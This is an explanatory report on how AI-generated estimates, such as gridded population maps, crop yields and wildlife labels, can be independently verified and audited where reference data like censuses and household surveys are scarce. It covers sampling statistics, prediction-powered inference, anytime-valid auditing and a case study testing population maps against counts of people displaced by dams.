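# Independent verification and audit of AI outputs where reference data is scarce

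## Verification, audit and the shortage of reference data

Governments and aid agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate things that nobody has recently measured, such as a district's population, poverty levels, food prices and causes of death. Independent verification means checking these estimates against evidence that did not come from the system that produced them. Such evidence is scarce in many of the places where demand for the estimates is highest, because the lack of recent data, such as a census, both creates the demand and leaves little to check the estimates against.

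A gridded population map divides land into small cells and estimates how many people live in each. It might give a figure of 400 for a square kilometre where no census has been taken for twenty years. Nigeria, for example, held its last census in 2006, and its planners have relied on projections since (allAfrica, *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census*). Only part of the figure of 400 comes from machine learning. Typically, software trained on labelled pictures identifies buildings in satellite images, and a statistical model then estimates the population from those buildings, old census totals and survey results. WorldPop's *From Missing Censuses to Smarter Decisions* (2026), an account of a talk by the population geographer Andrew Tatem, describes a mixture of satellite imagery, surveys, censuses and mobile phone data.

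A team could check the figure by walking the cell and counting its residents. If they found 250, the map would be off by 150 in that cell, provided the team used the same boundary, a similar date and the same definition of a resident (a herder away for the season may or may not count). The team would learn little about the cell next door. Vaccination registers or school rolls could also raise doubts about the figure, though each covers only some residents. A narrow error margin produced by the model itself is almost no evidence that the figure is right, and neither is a second map that starts from the same twenty-year-old census.

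### What counts as a check

Reference data are verified observations against which AI outputs can be compared. They can be wrong, although practitioners often call them "ground truth". After South Africa's 2022 census, statisticians ran a post-enumeration survey, a separate survey that measures how complete a census was. SciTechDaily's *Vanishing Populations* (2025), which carries a University of Southampton summary of a paper in *Science*, reports that the survey pointed to an undercount of up to 31%. A population map that matched the raw census count exactly would have reproduced the full undercount.

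Verification is checking whether an output, or a set of outputs, is correct, for example by counting the people in the cell. An audit is a structured examination of a system and its outputs against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported finding. An evaluation, which people often confuse with an audit, measures how well a system performs on some test and need not determine whether that performance is good enough.

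ICF, the American company that runs the Demographic and Health Surveys, a large programme of household surveys, is developing an AI tool that drafts a survey's final report from its statistical tables. *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), from the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, reports that the tool's first draft reached 86% accuracy in a test against Lesotho's final report, which the developers had withheld from the model during training. This test was an evaluation, whereas an audit of the same tool would fix its criteria beforehand, for instance that no sentence in a draft may contradict the table behind it. An audit would also look at who corrects the drafts before a ministry publishes them, and would end with a finding of pass or fail.

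The word "independent" can describe either the auditor or the data. An independent auditor has no stake in the result. Independent data did not go into the AI system, and its errors have different causes from the system's own. One kind of independence does not guarantee the other. A university team with no ties to the mapmakers may test the map against the same projection used to build it. The mapmakers may send enumerators to new villages and test their own work against sound new counts, but they might not publish a bad result. Data that the system never used can also share its errors. If a second set of building outlines played no part in making the map but comes from satellite images in which the same trees hide the same houses, the two will agree even though both are too low.

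Circular validation means testing an output against data that went into it or was derived from it. Suppose mapmakers take an official projection of 4 million people for a province and spread them over the cells of a population map, placing more people where there are more buildings. A reviewer then adds up the cells, gets 4 million and reports perfect agreement with the official figure. The totals would match even if only 3 million people lived in the province, because the mapmakers made the cells add up to the projection.

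Statistical bias is error that leans in one direction on average, whereas scatter cancels out. Bias in this sense is not prejudice, though a biased estimate may harm one group more than another. If the map assigns 400 people to each of ten cells and field teams find 300 in five of them and 500 in the rest, every cell is wrong by 100 but the total of 4,000 is exactly right. If they find 320 in each, every cell is wrong by only 80, but the total is too high by 800. An official ordering vaccines for the whole area should prefer the map with scattered errors, while one choosing which village gets a clinic may prefer the biased map because it ranks the villages correctly. When a webinar participant asked how anyone could trust population estimates without a reliable benchmark, Tatem answered, according to WorldPop, that validation depends on the intended use and that his group works with national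 statistics offices to compare model outputs with field observations and local knowledge.

Accuracy also differs from confidence. A model may give a range with its estimate of 400, say 350 to 450, which shows how far off the estimate might plausibly be if the model's assumptions hold. Accuracy is closeness to the true number, and measuring it requires an observation from outside the model. If the building detector misses every house under tree cover, the range may be no wider. Ranges are still useful, because a vaccine planner who knows the upper bound can order enough doses to reach every child. But a narrow range does not prove that anyone has checked the figure.

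### How reference data can be short

"Scarce data" covers several different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes nobody has collected the reference data. In much of Africa most deaths go unregistered, and in India officials register most deaths but record no cause for most of them (Our World in Data, *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*). Auditors of an AI system that assigns causes of death in such places have no register to check it against. Fieldwork can supply the missing data, but it costs money.

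In some places, reference data exist but are old. India last held a census in 2011, when it counted 1.21 billion people. The United Nations estimate for 2023 was 1.43 billion, about 220 million more. The former census commissioner C. Chandramouli argues, in a book covered by the Hindustan Times article *Gap in counting Indians left epistemic void*, that this remains a modelled figure without a new census. The lack of a new census seems to affect local data badly. The 2011 census listed 7,935 towns, while scholars now estimate that there are more than 10,000 urban settlements, so over a fifth are missing from official records. A test based on the 2011 list would mark a model wrong for correctly identifying one of the missing settlements.

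Data may also miss some groups, even in rich countries. The 2020 United States census probably undercounted the Latino population by 2.9 million people, according to SciTechDaily. Coverage can also be narrow by design. The Demographic and Health Surveys, for example, have historically concentrated on adults of reproductive age. An accuracy score computed on the people interviewers reached is weak evidence of a model's accuracy for those they missed, and the two groups tend to differ in the things the model tries to estimate.

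Political disputes are a separate difficulty, because more fieldwork may not settle them. In Nigeria, population figures affect constituency boundaries and the sharing of public money, and past censuses have drawn accusations of regional interest. The government approved about ₦800 billion for a new count, and the census agency spent nearly ₦200 billion on preparations, including more than 760,000 digital devices. The government then postponed the 2023 count indefinitely, as allAfrica reports, citing funding and security problems as well as political sensitivities. In the United States, the dispute is over definitions. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2026 would change a person's "usual residence" from the place where they mostly live and sleep to the place that their tax records support. A campaign group opposed to the rule, cited in The New Republic's *Trump Census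 Rule Change Could Leave Millions of Americans Uncounted*, estimates that it could leave out as many as 38 million people who do not file taxes. Whatever the true number, a population model that was accurate under the old definition could be judged wrong under the new one, even if no one has moved.

Governments can also withhold data they have collected. SciTechDaily reports that 204 countries carried out a census between 2015 and 2024, and that 24 of them, with a quarter of the world's population, have not published the results.

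Some facts become observable only years after the decision that needed them. Nobody can check a forecast of how many of this year's newborns will reach age five until five years have passed. Population projections have the same weakness. Scroll.in's *Around the world, counting people is getting harder* notes that Paraguay's latest census found a population one-fifth smaller than previously thought. Until that census, officials had no full count to expose the error, and any AI estimate that agreed with the old figure would have looked sound.

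### The Demographic and Health Surveys

Reference data can also disappear from places that once had them. The clearest recent case is the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) began funding in 1984. Interviewers typically visit 5,000 to 30,000 households in a country about every five years and ask standard questions about births, child deaths, nutrition, schooling, water and illness. The programme supported more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries and released the data for free.

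For some facts, these surveys were the only source. The United Nations relies on them alone to estimate how many women die in pregnancy and childbirth in 24 countries, according to Our World in Data. Elsewhere, the surveys gave researchers an independent check on official records. John Wilmoth, the director of the UN Population Division, told a conference in May 2026 that the surveys supplied 16% of the data on under-five mortality behind the UN's 2024 population estimates, and 57% for the least developed countries.

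The US government ended the Demographic and Health Surveys programme on 24 February 2025, according to PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025). Jerving (2026) reported in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, for the news site Devex, that the cancelled contract was worth $236.8 million and was due to run until 2029. More than twenty surveys were in progress. In ten countries, including Nigeria, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo, interviewers had finished collecting data, but nobody had fully analysed it.

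Donors then partly rescued the survey programme. The Gates Foundation committed $39,379,417 over 35 months from July 2025, according to its public grant record, *ICF Incorporated, L.L.C* (2025). Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. ICF reopened the data archive and resumed some of the interrupted work, and by May 2026 it had 15 surveys under way and had released six new datasets in six months, according to PRB. National surveys in the same family have also continued to produce results. India published findings from a survey of nearly 679,000 households. Ray (2026) calls that survey the largest pillar of the network in *Lessons from one of the world's largest health surveys*. In Côte d'Ivoire, where the US withdrawal had disrupted a survey, the planning ministry and UNICEF had completed 37.8% of data collection by July, according to Connectionivoirienne's *Enquête démographique et de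 santé (EDS-MICS 2026)* (2026).

The surviving survey programme is narrower than the one the US government ended. *Written evidence* (Abdel Ghany, 2026), submitted to a committee of the British parliament, lists the loss of training for national statisticians, technical support, research on survey methods, and data collection outside a small group of priority countries. ICF has also paused the revision of the core questionnaire, so new surveys will keep using the last edition's questions. The Gates funding ends in June 2028, and a UN task force does not plan to report on long-term solutions until March 2027.

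American funding may return in another form. In July 2026 the State Department invited proposals for population surveys and disease surveillance, offering up to $80 million over five years. The call names the DHS as a platform to build on, but, as Mather observed in *New State Department Funding Opportunity on Population-Based Surveys and Surveillance*, its list of priorities omits reproductive health and family planning. By November the department had publicly announced no awards, according to *The Advancing Global Health Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism*, an analysis by KFF, an American health policy organisation. At the end of 2026 the DHS is running on a smaller scale than before, with no secure funding beyond the middle of 2028.

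The loss matters doubly for AI, because analysts use such surveys both to train models and to test their estimates. To estimate living standards from satellite images, for example, they fit a model that links images of surveyed villages to the survey results, then apply it to villages that no interviewer visited. To test the model, they hold back some of the surveyed villages from the fitting and compare its predictions with what households there told the interviewers.

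When surveys stop, models become harder to train and validate, but they still produce figures. Suppose that metal roofs marked out richer households in 2015 and that by 2026 almost every family has one. A model fitted to the older survey will overstate incomes across whole districts, and without a new survey, analysts have no recent interviews to reveal the error. The map will have the same resolution and neat ranges as before. Tatem closed his talk by warning that the high-quality demographic data needed to train and validate AI systems are becoming less available in many places, and that around a third of the world's population went uncounted in the latest census round.

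Even while the surveys run, held-back survey data are only partly an independent source by the definition above, because the same interviewers collected them with the same form as the data that went into the model. If richer families tend to hide assets from interviewers, reported wealth will be too low in both sets of villages, and the model will score well for reproducing the error.

Anyone who wants to test the figure of 400 therefore has to decide how to learn the most when there is money for only a few dozen field counts on a map of a million cells, and what evidence to use where there are no counts. They also have to decide whether to count first in the places with the least data, where each count is likely to cost the most, or in the places where a wrong figure would do the most harm. Another choice is who should do the checking: the people who made the map, the statistics office that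 uses it, or an outside body with the power to demand the data and publish what it finds.

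## Checking a small random sample

When a team can pay for only a few hundred field counts on a map of a million cells, how it picks the cells matters more than how many it visits. Suppose a cell is wrong if the map's figure is off by more than a quarter. Four fifths of the cells are in open country, where 5% are wrong. The rest are under forest, where the building detector misses houses and 40% are wrong, so 12% of all cells are wrong.

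Suppose one team visits 3,000 map cells near roads, all in open country, and another visits 300 cells chosen at random from the whole map. The roadside team will find about 5% wrong, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point by the usual formula. The other team will find about 12% wrong, with a margin of just under four points. The random sample gives a less precise estimate, but its range will usually contain the true error rate. The roadside range will miss it, and another 30,000 roadside visits would only narrow that range around the wrong number. A random sample of 300 cells gives almost the same margin for a map of ten thousand cells as for one of a million.

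Something similar happened in India in 2021, when two surveys tracked the share of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. One had a median of 25,000 respondents, who were not a random sample. The other, a designed survey by the polling firm CVoter, had about 2,700. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared both with the government's vaccination records and found that the large survey's errors averaged 37% and the small one's 14%. Both surveys overstated uptake, so a designed sample doesn't guarantee accuracy. It can still be skewed, for instance, by people who refuse to answer.

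Statisticians describe the damage as a loss of effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. If a convenient survey is off by 10 percentage points on a question that splits people roughly in half, then even if thousands of people took part, it is no more accurate than a random sample of about 25.

Checking a sample of outputs proves very little about the unchecked ones unless the sample is chosen at random. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derived the range of possible overall accuracy when the unchecked outputs might all be right or all be wrong. By their formula, an auditor who verifies 200 of 8,000 outputs and finds 180 correct knows only that between 2.25% and 99.75% of the whole set is correct. If the 200 were chosen at random, the auditor can estimate that about 90% of the whole set is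 correct, give or take 4 percentage points.

### How many checks are enough

If 100 randomly chosen outputs all turn out to be correct, the system's error rate is probably no higher than about 3%, at 95% confidence. With a 3% error rate, the chance of drawing 100 correct outputs would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%. For any sample larger than about 30 in which every output is correct, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of outputs checked, which is known as the rule of three. Ruling out an error rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 checks without an error.

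Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool such trials, cautions that finding no events does not mean there is no risk, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search for harm was. If a checker catches only half of all errors, the upper limit on the error rate doubles, so even after 100 clean checks the error rate could be 6%.

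If 100 random checks find no errors, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%. Most samples contain some errors, though, and a single one raises that limit to about 4.7%. Five errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 1.6% to 11%. An auditor needs about 385 checks to measure an error rate of 10% to within 3 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many checks, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

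These numbers buy one answer for the whole set of outputs. A ministry that wants to know whether the map is sound in each of 30 districts needs a separate sample in every one of them. The rule of three applies to subgroups in just the same way, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for the age and sex groups in drug trials. For an AI system that answers questions in four languages, the number multiplies again:

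| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks for one overall answer | For each of 30 districts | For each district in 4 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 90,000 | 360,000 |

If 300 checks were spread evenly over the 30 districts and found no errors, each district would have only ten checks, too few to rule out an error rate of 25% there. If a separate 95% interval were calculated for each district, one or two of the thirty would probably exclude the true rate by chance.

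An overall agreement rate can hide large differences between categories. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, examined a language-model tool that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. Human annotators had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The tool agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. Even if the tool agreed with the annotators on all 81 notes in one category, its error rate there could still be about 3.6%.

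Auditors can estimate accuracy slightly more precisely from a fixed number of checks by sorting the cases into groups and sampling within each. Choi and colleagues tested this by simulating thousands of audits of the language model GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. They grouped the model's answers by its stated confidence. A random sample of 200 answers without grouping would have a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Dividing the 200 checks among the groups in proportion to their size reduced the error to 2.5 points, but checking the same number of answers in every group raised it to 4.6 points, because too few checks went to the large groups. The confidence scores did not have to be accurate, since they were used only to sort the answers.

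### Combining the sample with the AI's predictions

An auditor who has only 100 measurements also has the AI's prediction for every other case. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a way to use both that requires no assumptions about how the AI system works. For an average, the calculation is short:

estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (measured − predicted) in the random sample

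Suppose an agency wants the mean maize yield of 10,000 fields, and a model using satellite images predicts a mean of 2.4 tonnes per hectare. Fieldworkers then measure the yield in 100 fields chosen at random. For each field, the analyst subtracts the predicted yield from the measured yield. The differences average −0.3, so the model overestimated yields, and the corrected estimate is 2.4 − 0.3 = 2.1 tonnes per hectare.

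The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth because of chance in sampling. It equals the standard deviation of the values (how spread out they are) divided by the square root of the sample size. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 0.05, which gives a 95% range of roughly 2.0 to 2.2. The measured yields vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so an analyst who ignored the model and averaged the 100 measurements would have a standard error of 0.10. Matching the combined estimate would then take 400 measured fields.

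The model's bias does not reduce precision here. If the model had overstated every yield by two tonnes, the correction would have been larger, but the standard error would have been the same. Precision depends on how much the model's errors vary from field to field. A model whose predictions are unrelated to the real yields can make the estimate less precise than using the sample alone. If the predictions and the yields both have a spread of 1.0, their differences have a spread of about 1.4, and the standard error rises to 0.14.

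A refinement avoids most of this danger by multiplying every prediction by a weight. A weight of 0 leaves out the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) includes the weighted formula and notes that, for any weight fixed in advance, the estimate has no bias even if the predictions do. In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic showed how to choose the weight from the data so that, in large samples, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the measurements alone. The guarantee is weaker for small samples, and Choi and colleagues point out that estimating the weight from a few labels adds uncertainty.

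The method depends on choosing the measured cases at random. Suppose the 100 fields all lay near roads, where the model overstates yields by 0.3 tonnes, while in the remote four fifths of the region it overstates them by 0.6. The true mean would be 1.86 tonnes, but the agency would still report 2.1 with a standard error of 0.05. The correction also applies only to the average. Individual predictions remain as scattered as before, so an insurer cannot use a corrected mean to identify which farmer lost a crop. An analyst who wants a corrected mean for each district needs measured fields in each district.

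### The crop-yield study

*Scalable Vision-Guided Crop Yield Estimation* (Li, Irgau and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nearly 20,000 rice and maize fields in Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The data came from Pula, a crop insurance company that employs two of the study's five authors. Area-based crop insurance depends on the average yield of a zone. Fieldworkers estimate this by harvesting and weighing small plots, known as crop cuts, which takes time. Li and colleagues asked how much ordinary photographs of the fields could improve the precision of these estimates.

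For every field in the dataset, workers had made two crop cuts at random spots and taken photographs. The team treated the average of the two cuts as the true yield. They took a neural network already trained on general images and trained it further to predict yield from a photograph, then adjusted the predictions with a simple regression on each field's coordinates. They split the fields into five parts and predicted the yields in each part with a network trained on the other four. Otherwise, the network would have looked more accurate on the measured fields than it was on the others, and the correction for the others would have been too small.

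The photographs predicted differences between neighbouring fields poorly, accounting for 14% to 26% of the variation in yield within a zone, depending on the country and year. They still made the combined estimate more precise. Matching its precision with crop cuts alone would have taken 12% more cuts for maize in both Zambian seasons, 23% more for maize in Zimbabwe, and 73% more for rice in Nigeria.

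The rice result needs more caution than the others because it rests on 826 fields in 29 zones, against more than 18,000 fields for maize. Li and colleagues also derived a formula for the expected gain in large samples. It gives an improvement of roughly a fifth for rice, assuming the photographs' average predictive power and four photographed fields for each measured one. They acknowledge that the strong rice result does not match their theory, although the theoretical values fall within the margins of error. They suggest that the more even distribution of rice yields may have helped.

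The study was also partly a simulation. Every field in the data had both photographs and crop cuts, but the method is meant for regions where many fields have only photographs. Li and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly sampling from the existing fields, with four times as many "photograph only" fields as measured ones. The 95% ranges contained the assumed true mean 95% of the time for rice and between 92% and 93% of the time for maize. Crop cuts alone did only slightly better for maize, because many maize fields yielded nothing and a few yielded a great deal, which makes small samples unreliable. A real programme would still have to send people to photograph the extra fields, so it would save time on harvesting and weighing but few journeys.

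### Stopping early and choosing the next case

Auditors rarely want to fix the number of checks in advance. If the first 50 field counts show very poor results, another 250 seem wasteful. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval has a one in twenty chance of missing the truth only when the sample size is chosen beforehand. An auditor who computes a new interval after every batch has another chance of missing it each time, and one who stops at the first favorable result may be reporting a chance result. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses the truth is about 19%. Zhou and colleagues note that a tester who keeps looking indefinitely is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis. A mapmaker who controls when the audit stops could therefore get a good result without falsifying any checks.

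Anytime-valid methods give ranges that hold at every sample size at once, so the auditor may stop whenever she likes. They are based on the mathematics of betting. Suppose a mapmaker's critics say 10% of the cells are wrong, and an auditor suspects the true rate is lower. She starts with a stake of 1. Each correct cell multiplies her money by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each wrong cell halves it. If the critics are right, the game is fair, because nine gains and one halving in every ten cells give an average multiplier of exactly 1. In a fair game, the chance that her money ever reaches 20 times the stake is at most one in 20. If it reaches that level, she can reject the 10% claim at 95% confidence, no matter how often she checked along the way.

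If the auditor finds no errors, she can rule out an error rate of 10% after 56 cells, and each error she finds means she needs about 13 more correct cells. With a plan fixed in advance, she could have ruled out 10% after 29 cells, but only if all of them were correct. To get a range of error rates instead of a single verdict, she plays the same game against every possible rate and keeps those she has not yet ruled out.

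The same approach lets her choose the next case based on earlier results, as long as she records the selection probabilities. If she gives forest cells three times the chance of selection because earlier checks found more errors there, each forest result must count for a third as much in the total. Every unchecked cell must keep some chance of selection. Otherwise the audit will miss any remaining errors in areas that looked safe early on.

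### Wildlife records and biodiversity credits

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) built an audit of this kind for biodiversity credits, which companies buy to fund conservation. Landowners place automatic cameras on their land, and their payment depends on a score based partly on the species in the pictures. The team had 33,403 camera records from Kenya, each with a submitted species label and an expert's correction. They do not attribute the submitted labels specifically to AI, but automated classifiers are common in this work, and they cite one widely used classifier with an error rate of 18.2% on unfamiliar images.

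One part of the score measures diversity as an effective number of species, which is 8 for eight equally common species and lower if a few dominate. The submitted labels gave 8.16 and the expert labels gave 4.94, so the errors inflated this number by 65%. A plain error rate would not have shown this because it counts every mistake equally. Mistaking a cow for a lion adds a rare species to the list, while confusing two common antelopes changes diversity little.

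The audit program uses past checks to predict which groups of records are likely to contain mistakes that affect the score, and sends more of those records to the expert. It still picks some records by random sampling. In 100 simulated audits, it needed a median of 603 expert checks to find the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points. The same statistical method needed 814 with purely random selection, and an earlier anytime-valid method needed 4,021. Most of the reduction therefore came from a statistical method that makes better use of each check, and a smaller part came from targeting likely mistakes. Targeting mattered more for the diversity score, where it cut the median number of checks from 2,550 to 1,625. It made almost no difference on a news text collection in which only 1.2% of the labels were wrong (281 checks against 293).

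Lin and colleagues also tested a method that needs fewer checks and relies on a statistical model of how labelling mistakes occur. It needed only 250 checks for the diversity score, and its range contained the true score when the audit stopped in 96 of 100 audits. But in 29 of the 100, the range had excluded the true score at some earlier point, so an auditor who stopped for another reason, such as running out of budget, could easily have published a wrong range. All of these audits replayed records that an expert had already corrected. The team has not validated any actual credit or payment.

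### Hunting for failures

Some auditors look for the worst cases rather than an average. They follow hunches from one case to the next, so they cannot say how likely each case was to be selected. Zhou and colleagues found that such a search can show that a system performs below a set standard for some sizeable group of cases, sometimes after about 20 checks. It cannot be used to estimate the average error rate, because the auditors deliberately choose hard cases. In their test on the clinical-notes tool, an automated auditor learned to concentrate on the categories where the tool was weakest.

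A search that finds no failure proves much less. Zhou and colleagues found that auditing plans fixed in advance often passed systems that the team had deliberately given a weakness, because the plans seldom reached it. A buyer could have mistaken that result for proof that the system was sound. Auditors who find no failure can conclude that none exists only if they would eventually have found one had it existed.

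### Letting an AI labeller do part of the checking

A second AI system can do some of the checks at lower cost, but it also makes mistakes. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, tested this on records of AI agents writing software. Their method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure testers have not yet seen, and testers can stop once that limit is low enough. To bring it below 10%, the researchers needed on average 3,045 sessions, each with a trusted label for whether the agent had failed. When they had an imperfect AI labeller judge the sessions and used trusted labels on a random subset to correct for its errors, as in prediction-powered inference, they needed only 896 trusted labels.

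The auditors avoided 2,149 trusted labels but had to examine 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045, an increase of 5,898. This saves money only if running and machine-labelling a session costs less than about a third as much as a trusted label. Extra cases cost almost nothing for a map whose predictions already exist, but they may cost much more for an AI agent that works for an hour on each task. The trusted labels in the experiment came from a stronger AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the study shows how the saving works but gives little evidence of how well people would have agreed with either machine.

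Every true failure must have some chance of a trusted check, including failures that the AI labeller has marked as successes. If the testers verify only the sessions it flags, they will never find a kind of failure that it always misses.

Choi and colleagues got less encouraging results when they used human labels to measure how often an AI judge errs and corrected the judge's verdicts accordingly. They had each of eight models judge the other seven, making 56 pairs. Even under favourable assumptions, the method needed fewer human labels than plain random checking for only six pairs on a set of text questions, and for none on a set of questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were right, so a judge could score well by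 approving nearly everything, but such a judge is little help in estimating how many are wrong.

### Where random checks fall short

A random sample needs a list to draw from. The cells of a gridded population map form a complete list, so a team can pick cells at random and record every dwelling inside them. Complete lists of people or settlements are harder to find. An auditor who samples towns from India's 2011 census cannot select newer towns that are missing from it. An AI system's records list all its outputs but omit anyone for whom it produced none. An aid agency that checks 300 random recipients can learn how many should not have received money, but not how many eligible people were left out (exclusion error), so tests of aid targeting use surveys of all households in an area.

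To save on travel, teams may visit many homes in a few places. If a building detector fails because of the trees around a village, it fails for the whole village. Three hundred homes in ten villages may then provide little more information than ten homes chosen at random, and an analyst who uses the usual formula with a sample size of 300 will report an uncertainty range that is far too narrow.

Some places are too dangerous to visit. If fighting closes 15% of the cells and the team finds 10% of the others wrong, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 8.5% to 23.5%, before allowing for sampling error. Visiting more of the safe cells will not narrow that range. Replacing each closed cell with a peaceful neighbour gives a single estimate, but it assumes that the map is equally accurate on both sides of the front line, even though war may well have emptied one side and filled the other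 with displaced families.

Small samples are likely to miss rare errors, even where access is easy. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks with no errors found. If a map omits a refugee camp that covers 20 of its million cells, a random sample of 300 cells has a 0.6% chance of including any part of the camp, though tens of thousands of people may live there. Sampling suspicious cells more heavily helps only when somebody has a reason for suspicion, such as a report of new arrivals. The method of Li, Hays and colleagues covers failures that nobody has thought of, but it bounds only their probability, not the harm they do. A 10% chance of a new kind of failure may be tolerable if the result is untidy code, but not if it is a wrong drug dose.

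Crop cuts and expert species labels, which served as the truth in the studies above, can also be wrong. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs, a system with a true error rate of 1% will appear to have one of about 3%. An auditor who knows how often the checkers err can correct for this. Prediction-powered inference does not make this correction by itself, because it adjusts the AI's predictions to whatever the fieldworkers report. If the scales in the maize example read 0.2 tonnes too high, the agency will publish a mean of 2.1, with a standard error of 0.05, when the true mean is 1.9.

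## Independent data sources and the dispute over population maps

Field counts are expensive, and nobody can now count the people who lived in a village in 2000. But other organisations count people and record prices for their own purposes. Vaccination teams list children, dam builders list the families they have to move, and charities record the price of maize before they hand out cash. An auditor can check an AI output against such a record if the record passes three tests.

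The record must be independent, meaning that it was not used in the model, even indirectly, and that its errors have different causes from the model's. If a statistics office uses vaccination registers to update its population projection, and a mapmaker starts from that projection, the registers can no longer test the map. The record must also measure the same quantity as the model, in the same place and at the same time. If a school has 300 pupils and a map shows 250 school-age children in the village, the map may be wrong, or 50 pupils may walk in from elsewhere.

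Checking a model against a record that shares its inputs or errors makes the model look more accurate than it is. If the record measures something slightly different from what the model estimates, the model usually looks less accurate than it is, because every mismatch counts as an error. A mismatch of this kind was the central issue in a recent dispute about population maps.

### How the maps place people

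Most global population maps start from census totals and divide each total among the grid cells in the area it covers. Woods, McKeen and colleagues (2025) call this the top-down method in *Global gridded multi-temporal datasets to support human population distribution modelling*. Bottom-up models use counts from sample areas to predict the population everywhere else, which makes them useful where a census is missing or unreliable.

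Top-down maps differ in how they divide the total. Gridded Population of the World (GPW) spreads it evenly over each census unit and uses no machine learning. WorldPop's global map uses a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the results of many decision trees. As *The spatial allocation of population* (Leyk, Gaughan and colleagues, 2019) explains, the model learns which features, such as roads or land cover, go with dense settlement, and predicts a density for every cell. The mapmakers then use these predictions as weights. If a district has 10,000 people and one cell has three times the predicted density of its neighbour, that cell receives three times as many people.

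Machine learning therefore distributes each district's census total within the district, so any undercount in the census carries over to the map.

### Counting the people moved by dams

Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested five global population maps against counts of people displaced by dams. The counts come from the International Commission on Large Dams' register, which covers about 62,000 dams but gives the number of people resettled for only 2,699. The team kept rural reservoirs larger than one square kilometre whose dams date from 1980 or later, and ended up with 307 sites in 35 countries.

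These counts come from dam projects rather than a census. Dam companies usually count residents precisely, because they have to pay them compensation, according to *“Significant proportion” of world’s rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, a press release from the researchers' own university, Aalto. Compensation could also attract false claims, which would inflate the counts and make the maps look too low. Láng-Ritter and his co-authors worried more that dam authorities may understate resettlement to play down the harm, in which case the maps' true shortfall would be even larger.

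The Na Hang Dam in northern Vietnam, completed in 2008, shows how the comparison worked. The dam forced 4,000 people to move, and the researchers used population maps for 2000 to get a date before they left. For every dam, they chose a map year five to nine years before completion. They laid the outline of the reservoir over the map and added up the people in the cells inside it. Outlines traced from satellite images are on average 18.8% too small, partly because reservoirs are often not full when the satellite passes, so the researchers multiplied each total by 1.23. They then added the totals for all the sites and compared the sum with the total number of people resettled.

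Every map fell far short:

| Map | How it divides a census total among cells | Earliest map year | Shortfall at dam sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPop | Weights from machine learning | 2000 | 53% |
| GPW | Evenly | 2000 | 65% |
| GRUMP | Separates urban from rural land | 1990 | 67% |
| LandScan | Weights based on several kinds of geographic data | 2000 | 68% |
| GHS-POP | Built-up land recognised in satellite images | 1975 | 84% |

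Even WorldPop showed only 47 people for every 100 the dam authorities reported. More elaborate methods had no clear benefit, since GPW, which simply spreads people evenly, did better than LandScan and GHS-POP.

The ranking is less reliable than it appears because the percentages come from different sets of sites. Only 63 of the 307 sites have a map year of 2000 or later, so the WorldPop result uses at most 63. GHS-POP goes back to 1975, so the team could test it on many older sites that WorldPop has no map for. The only year that all five maps cover is 2000, which has 33 sites.

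China also accounts for 203 of the 307 sites, although these make up only about a quarter of the flooded area. The researchers repeated the analysis without China and reported very similar results overall, but *Billions uncounted?* (Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues, 2026) found large changes for individual maps. Without the Chinese sites, GRUMP's shortfall drops from 66.9% to 12.2%, while WorldPop's rises from 53.4% to 71.2%. The original study's recommendation of WorldPop for global work, which was based on its having the smallest bias, therefore depends on including the Chinese sites.

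The study also cannot measure the accuracy of current maps, because the team had no resettlement data to test maps for years after 2010. WorldPop's shortfall fell from about 80% for 2000 to 32% for 2010, and later maps may be better. But the worst of the 2010 maps still missed 77% of the people, according to Aalto University.

Mapmakers commonly expect their maps to be more accurate in richer countries, which hold better censuses. Láng-Ritter and colleagues found no clear effect of national income, but their trend analysis could compare only poor and middle-income countries with one another. It used only the 63 sites from 2000 onwards, and all 22 sites in high-income countries are older. It therefore provides almost no evidence on whether maps of rural Germany are better than maps of rural Laos, and is weak support for checking places with good data as much as places without.

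### Missing people or misplaced people

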